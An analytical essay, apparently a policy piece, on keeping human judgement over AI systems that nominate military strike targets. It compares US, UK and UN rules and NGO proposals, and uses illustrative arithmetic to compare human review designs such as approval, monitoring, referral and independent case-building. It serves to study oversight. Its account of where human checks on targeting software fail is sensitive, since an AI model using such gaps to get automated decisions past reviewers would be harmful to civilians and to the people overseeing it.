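Monitoring differs from approval mainly in what happens to nominations that nobody has time to review. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and a reviewer has time to check only 300, picked at random. Under either system, the reviewer catches 40% of the wrong nominations they check. If a person has to start each attack, the other 700 nominations wait, and 18 wrong attacks go ahead. If the software starts attacks and a person can only stop them, the 700 unchecked nominations also go ahead, and the number of wrong attacks rises to 88.

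The doctrine also says forces must avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix warns that automation does not replace human thinking. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. It also suggests that AI could quickly compare data from several platforms to corroborate a target. That would help only if the software checked where each report came from. Otherwise it could count copies of one old record as corroboration, as people apparently did before the Minab strike.

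### What Congress has considered

The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill could therefore cover decision-support systems, which are meant for planning attacks and which the directive leaves out. But it uses the same phrase as the directive and does not define what the judgement would consist of, so a commander could argue that 20 seconds per target was an appropriate level for junior militants.

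The bill would also put some of the directive's testing rules into law and require reports to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. It had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it in June 2026. Congress has already enacted a narrower rule in the defence act it passed in December 2025. That section, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the Secretary of Defense to give notice of waivers issued under the directive. These notices are useful for oversight of weapons, but the rule doesn't reach software outside the directive, because such software needs no waiver.

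Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the directive as a Pentagon official and later helped to run the aircraft experiment at West Point, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing the central role of humans in decisions about the use of force into law. The Republican senator Mike Rounds worried that any policy could be out of date within six months. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions.

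### Britain and the UN talks

Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In May 2026 Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary, because Britain's adversaries would not accept the same limits. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) summarised the Financial Times report as saying that officials were considering ending the requirement that humans always choose targets. The 2022 wording doesn't seem to be that strict, since the appropriate level of involvement depends on the context. According to a Greek account of the interview, in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), Carns made a similar point and said his position did not contradict official policy.

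Britain is also buying software that helps people choose targets. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that 26 companies won four-year contracts in January 2026 under Asgard, an army programme for finding and striking targets faster. The contracts cover what the Ministry of Defence calls the "Decide" part of the cycle, between sensing a target and hitting it. Asgard would feed into a larger network, which RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* describes as a way to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the services.

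Critics want firmer limits. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) argues for them in general terms, while *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) faults the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Overton's complaint seems more urgent, because without those records the ministry cannot find out whether any level of human involvement is working.

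States have been discussing lethal autonomous weapons at the UN under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Britain used to consider existing law sufficient. It has now joined a consensus on preparing a new instrument, according to a ministerial answer to parliament in December 2026 reported in UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. The states still have to decide how existing law applies, whether it needs developing, and whether the new instrument should be a binding protocol.

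Even a binding protocol might not cover a system like Lavender, because these talks concern weapons that detect, select and engage targets. A separate UN process, which held informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, covers military AI more broadly and could address software that nominates targets. It has produced no rules so far.

### Limits on pace and on profiling people

Campaigners proposed much stricter rules for the Geneva exchanges. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states meet several conditions. Users would need meaningful control, and the speed and scale of operations would have to stay within their "cognitive capacities". Decisions on the use of force would have to be deliberate and informed, so that a person's signature could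 not disguise an automated decision. States would also have to exclude unreliable data and data gathered in violation of human rights.

The moratorium's phrase "the basis" will cause arguments about how much AI may contribute. The Israeli military already maintains that an entry in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for identifying a target. If one extra piece of evidence is enough to satisfy the moratorium, an army could comply by adding something as weak as a male voice on the phone. But if any contribution from AI breaches it, forces would have to stop using software that picks out tanks, even though the case for banning that software is weaker.

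The condition about cognitive capacity could be more useful, because an army can measure it. Ten analysts who work 12-hour shifts and need an hour per file can review 120 files a day. If the software nominates 500 people, an army that accepts this limit has to leave 380 files for later, since reviewing them all that day would leave about 14 minutes for each. The army could find the right pace by planting files on known civilians in the queue and counting how many the analysts catch at different speeds.

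Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons only within limits on their targets, area and duration, and only if people can supervise them and switch them off. The proposal covers weapons that strike without a further human decision, so an army could comply and still let software nominate people as targets for an officer to approve.

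A ban on targeting people by profile would close that gap. Its supporters can point to Ahmad Zaidan, the journalist whose travel resembled a courier's. But analysts also build profiles without software, and may do it worse. A narrower ban would let a profile start an investigation but not count as evidence when a commander decides whether to strike. Under that rule, the NSA could still have used its better courier model to produce leads, but a strike based only on a Lavender rating and a check that the target was male would have been illegal.

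### Procedures for a ninety-second decision

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, published an essay on what a unit could do before its government settles these questions. In its scenario, a commander has 90 seconds at 2:47 a.m. to authorise a strike, and the commander's lawyer has 30 seconds to give advice. An ally supplied the model and built the file, and the screen shows a confidence of 0.94. According to the essay, the United States, Britain and NATO all require "appropriate" human judgement or oversight, and Australia has not published its own standard for this situation.

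It offers five draft procedures for units to try:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, the score, the name of the model and any warning about its data, and the commander acknowledges each one.
- Staff flag targets whose training data are of unknown origin, come from a partner, or belong to a recently updated model.
- A second person must authorise strikes above a set level of risk to civilians.
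- The lawyer asks five fixed questions.
- Every strike that began with AI gets a review afterwards, which records the model, the score and the evidence used to verify the target.

The lawyer's first question is the best part of the scheme because it requires corroboration. It asks whether the target is lawful on evidence the unit holds "independent of the AI". But the lawyer has only 30 seconds for five questions, or six seconds each, so somebody must have gathered that evidence beforehand. Reading out "0.94" is less helpful, and could make matters worse, unless the unit knows how often scores of 0.94 have been right in that place. The flag changes only the paperwork and the later review, so a strike on a target with suspect data can still go ahead under the same time limit.

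According to the essay, the defence department should also decide whether software needs a new legal review when its supplier retrains or replaces the model. This is sensible because an update can change who gets a score of 0.94 without changing how the screen looks.

An essay in War on the Rocks accepts that existing reviews cannot keep up with AI-enabled targeting and proposes redesigning them. It calls on allied governments to agree now on which judgements must stay human. Its main candidate is whether a strike is wise, which British practice separates from whether it is lawful. A better identification score would not help in the essay's example, where analysts have correctly identified an enemy commander and the expected civilian harm is within legal limits. But the commander is also in secret ceasefire talks, which his death would almost certainly end, and he is about to move.

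For the rest, the essay proposes a second AI system that would test each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic objections. Investigators would also have to be able to reconstruct how a target was nominated, as they did with the observers' reasoning after the Kabul strike. The proposal is promising, but the second system would need its own sources, such as public maps and recent images, because it would accept the same errors as the first if both read the same database.

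The table sets out which of the five decisions each rule or proposal covers.

| | Target class | Threshold | Case for one target | Approval | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (weapons only) | Senior review | Reliability standards only | No | "Appropriate" judgement | Yes |
| US doctrine of 2026, as reported | Commanders set priorities | No | AI helps to compare data | May give way to monitoring | By monitoring |
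| Senate bill | Unclear | Unclear | "Appropriate" judgement in planning | Unclear | Unclear |
| British policy (weapons only) | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on context | Depends on context | Unclear |
| Human Rights Watch | Limits on data | No | Pace that people can manage | Deliberate and informed | Unclear |
| ICRC (autonomous weapons) | No people | No | No | No | Yes |
| The Cove | No | No | Evidence apart from the AI | Second person for risky strikes | No |
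| War on the Rocks | No | No | AI opponent | Whether a strike is wise | No |

Hardly anything in the threshold column concerns the cut-off for nominations. The directive comes closest, since it makes a senior official responsible for minimum standards of risk and reliability, but those standards cover the whole system and don't determine who is nominated. This is a serious omission, because lowering the cut-off can add more civilians to the list of nominees than careful reviewers remove. A short rule could require a named commander to set the cut-off in writing after seeing the error rate among people just above it, and bar anyone from lowering it without the same approval and a new test.

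### The case for relying more on software

Many officers would object that most of these proposals treat human review as the safe option, although people also have a poor record. There is no public evidence that a model scored the white Corolla in Kabul. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* says that flawed intelligence is a more likely cause of the Minab strike than AI, and that people validated the target. If human review failed in both cases, adding more of it may achieve little.

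Speed can also save lives. A force that finds a rocket crew in two minutes instead of twenty may prevent the next launch, while a slow review can let the crew escape into a crowded street. Michael Kurilla, a retired general who ran US Central Command, said the command had built a system able to attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. Supporters of such systems argue that an army without one would lose to an enemy that had it, and that a longer or lost war would also kill civilians.

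Time pressure depends partly on how an army organises the work. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds for each decision, which is correct if one person decides every case in turn. With 20 qualified people working in parallel around the clock, each decision could take almost 29 minutes, and staff can check fixed targets weeks in advance. Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker who chooses a faster method cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. That seems right for a building on a planned list, but the argument is much weaker for the rocket crew, because the enemy determines how much time the attacker has.

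The strongest argument for software is that a well-tested system may deserve more weight than a tired reviewer. Suppose a calibrated model gives a man a 95% chance of being a real target, or odds of 19 to 1. The reviewer is so tired that he rejects 70% of civilians but also 30% of real targets. If the reviewer rejects this man, and his errors are independent of the model's, the odds fall to about 8 to 1, or 89%. Anyone who wanted the most accurate answer would still follow the model.

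But an army that treats a wrong strike as nine times as bad as a right one is good must be at least 90% certain before it strikes, and the 89% chance that remains after the reviewer's rejection is just short of that. So his objection should stop the strike even though he is probably wrong. In the second invented town, where only 65% of people with that score are members, his rejection would lower the chance to 44%. A reviewer can be much less accurate than the model and still be worth having, provided that a rejection stops the attack.

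### Three ways to arrange the review

An army could have someone review every nomination, or have the software refer only low-confidence ones and let the rest proceed without review. It could also require analysts to reach their own conclusion from the evidence before they see the score, and attack only when their conclusion and the score agree.

Directive 3000.09 already contains a form of referral to the operator. An autonomous weapon that cannot complete an attack within the limits its operator intended must end the attack or request more input from the operator. This works when the system can detect that something is wrong, but a mistake made with high confidence would not trigger the request.

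Suppose again that software makes 1,000 nominations. In a familiar place, 600 have high scores, of which 30 are wrong, and 400 have lower scores, of which 70 are wrong. In an unfamiliar place, the split between high and lower scores is the same, but 150 are wrong in each group. Reviewers who spend three minutes on every file catch 40% of the errors. If they spend the same total time on only the 400 files with lower scores, they have seven and a half minutes for each and catch 60% of the errors in those files. Either way, they mistakenly reject 5% of the real targets they review. Analysts who build their own case take half an hour per file, catch 80% of the errors and fail to confirm 20% of the real targets.

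| Design | Analysts' hours | Wrong approvals, familiar place | Wrong approvals, unfamiliar place | Real targets approved, familiar place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every nomination | 50 | 60 | 180 | 855 |
| Refer only lower scores | 50 | 58 | 210 | 884 |
| Build the case before seeing the score | 500 | 20 | 60 | 720 |

In the familiar place, referral does slightly better than reviewing everything, because analysts spend their time where most of the errors are. In the unfamiliar place, referral does worst, because all 150 errors with high scores, which make up most of the 210, go through without review. Reviewing every nomination gives analysts a chance to catch those errors, but they miss the plausible ones, which they cannot disprove in three minutes and may accept because the software scored them highly.

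Building the case first removes far more errors, but it takes ten times as many hours and leads to fewer real targets being approved. If the army has only 50 hours, its analysts can finish 100 files. In the familiar place, 100 files chosen at random would yield about 74 approvals, two of them wrong. Commanders who need hundreds of strikes a day will find this unacceptable, and they may be right where the targets are about to attack. It is much harder to see why the army couldn't wait when it is planning strikes on people's homes.

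An analyst who builds a separate case but relies on the record behind the score will often reach the same wrong answer as the software, and the 80% catch rate would then be far too high. None of the three designs can correct a badly defined target class. If the class includes police officers with no military role, the software will nominate them, and a careful analyst will confirm that they belong to the class. The designs also cannot find a real target who scored below the threshold, because no reviewer receives a file on that person.

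An army can make referral safer by changing what triggers it. For example, referring every case where the model's identification conflicts with public maps could catch a school that the model had misidentified with a high score. No equivalent map exists for people, so the army would also have to investigate a random sample of high-scoring cases. If it sampled 60 of the 600 and established each person's true status, it would expect to find three errors in the familiar place and 15 in the unfamiliar one. A result near 15 would be a reason to suspend the automatic approvals until somebody had retested the model.
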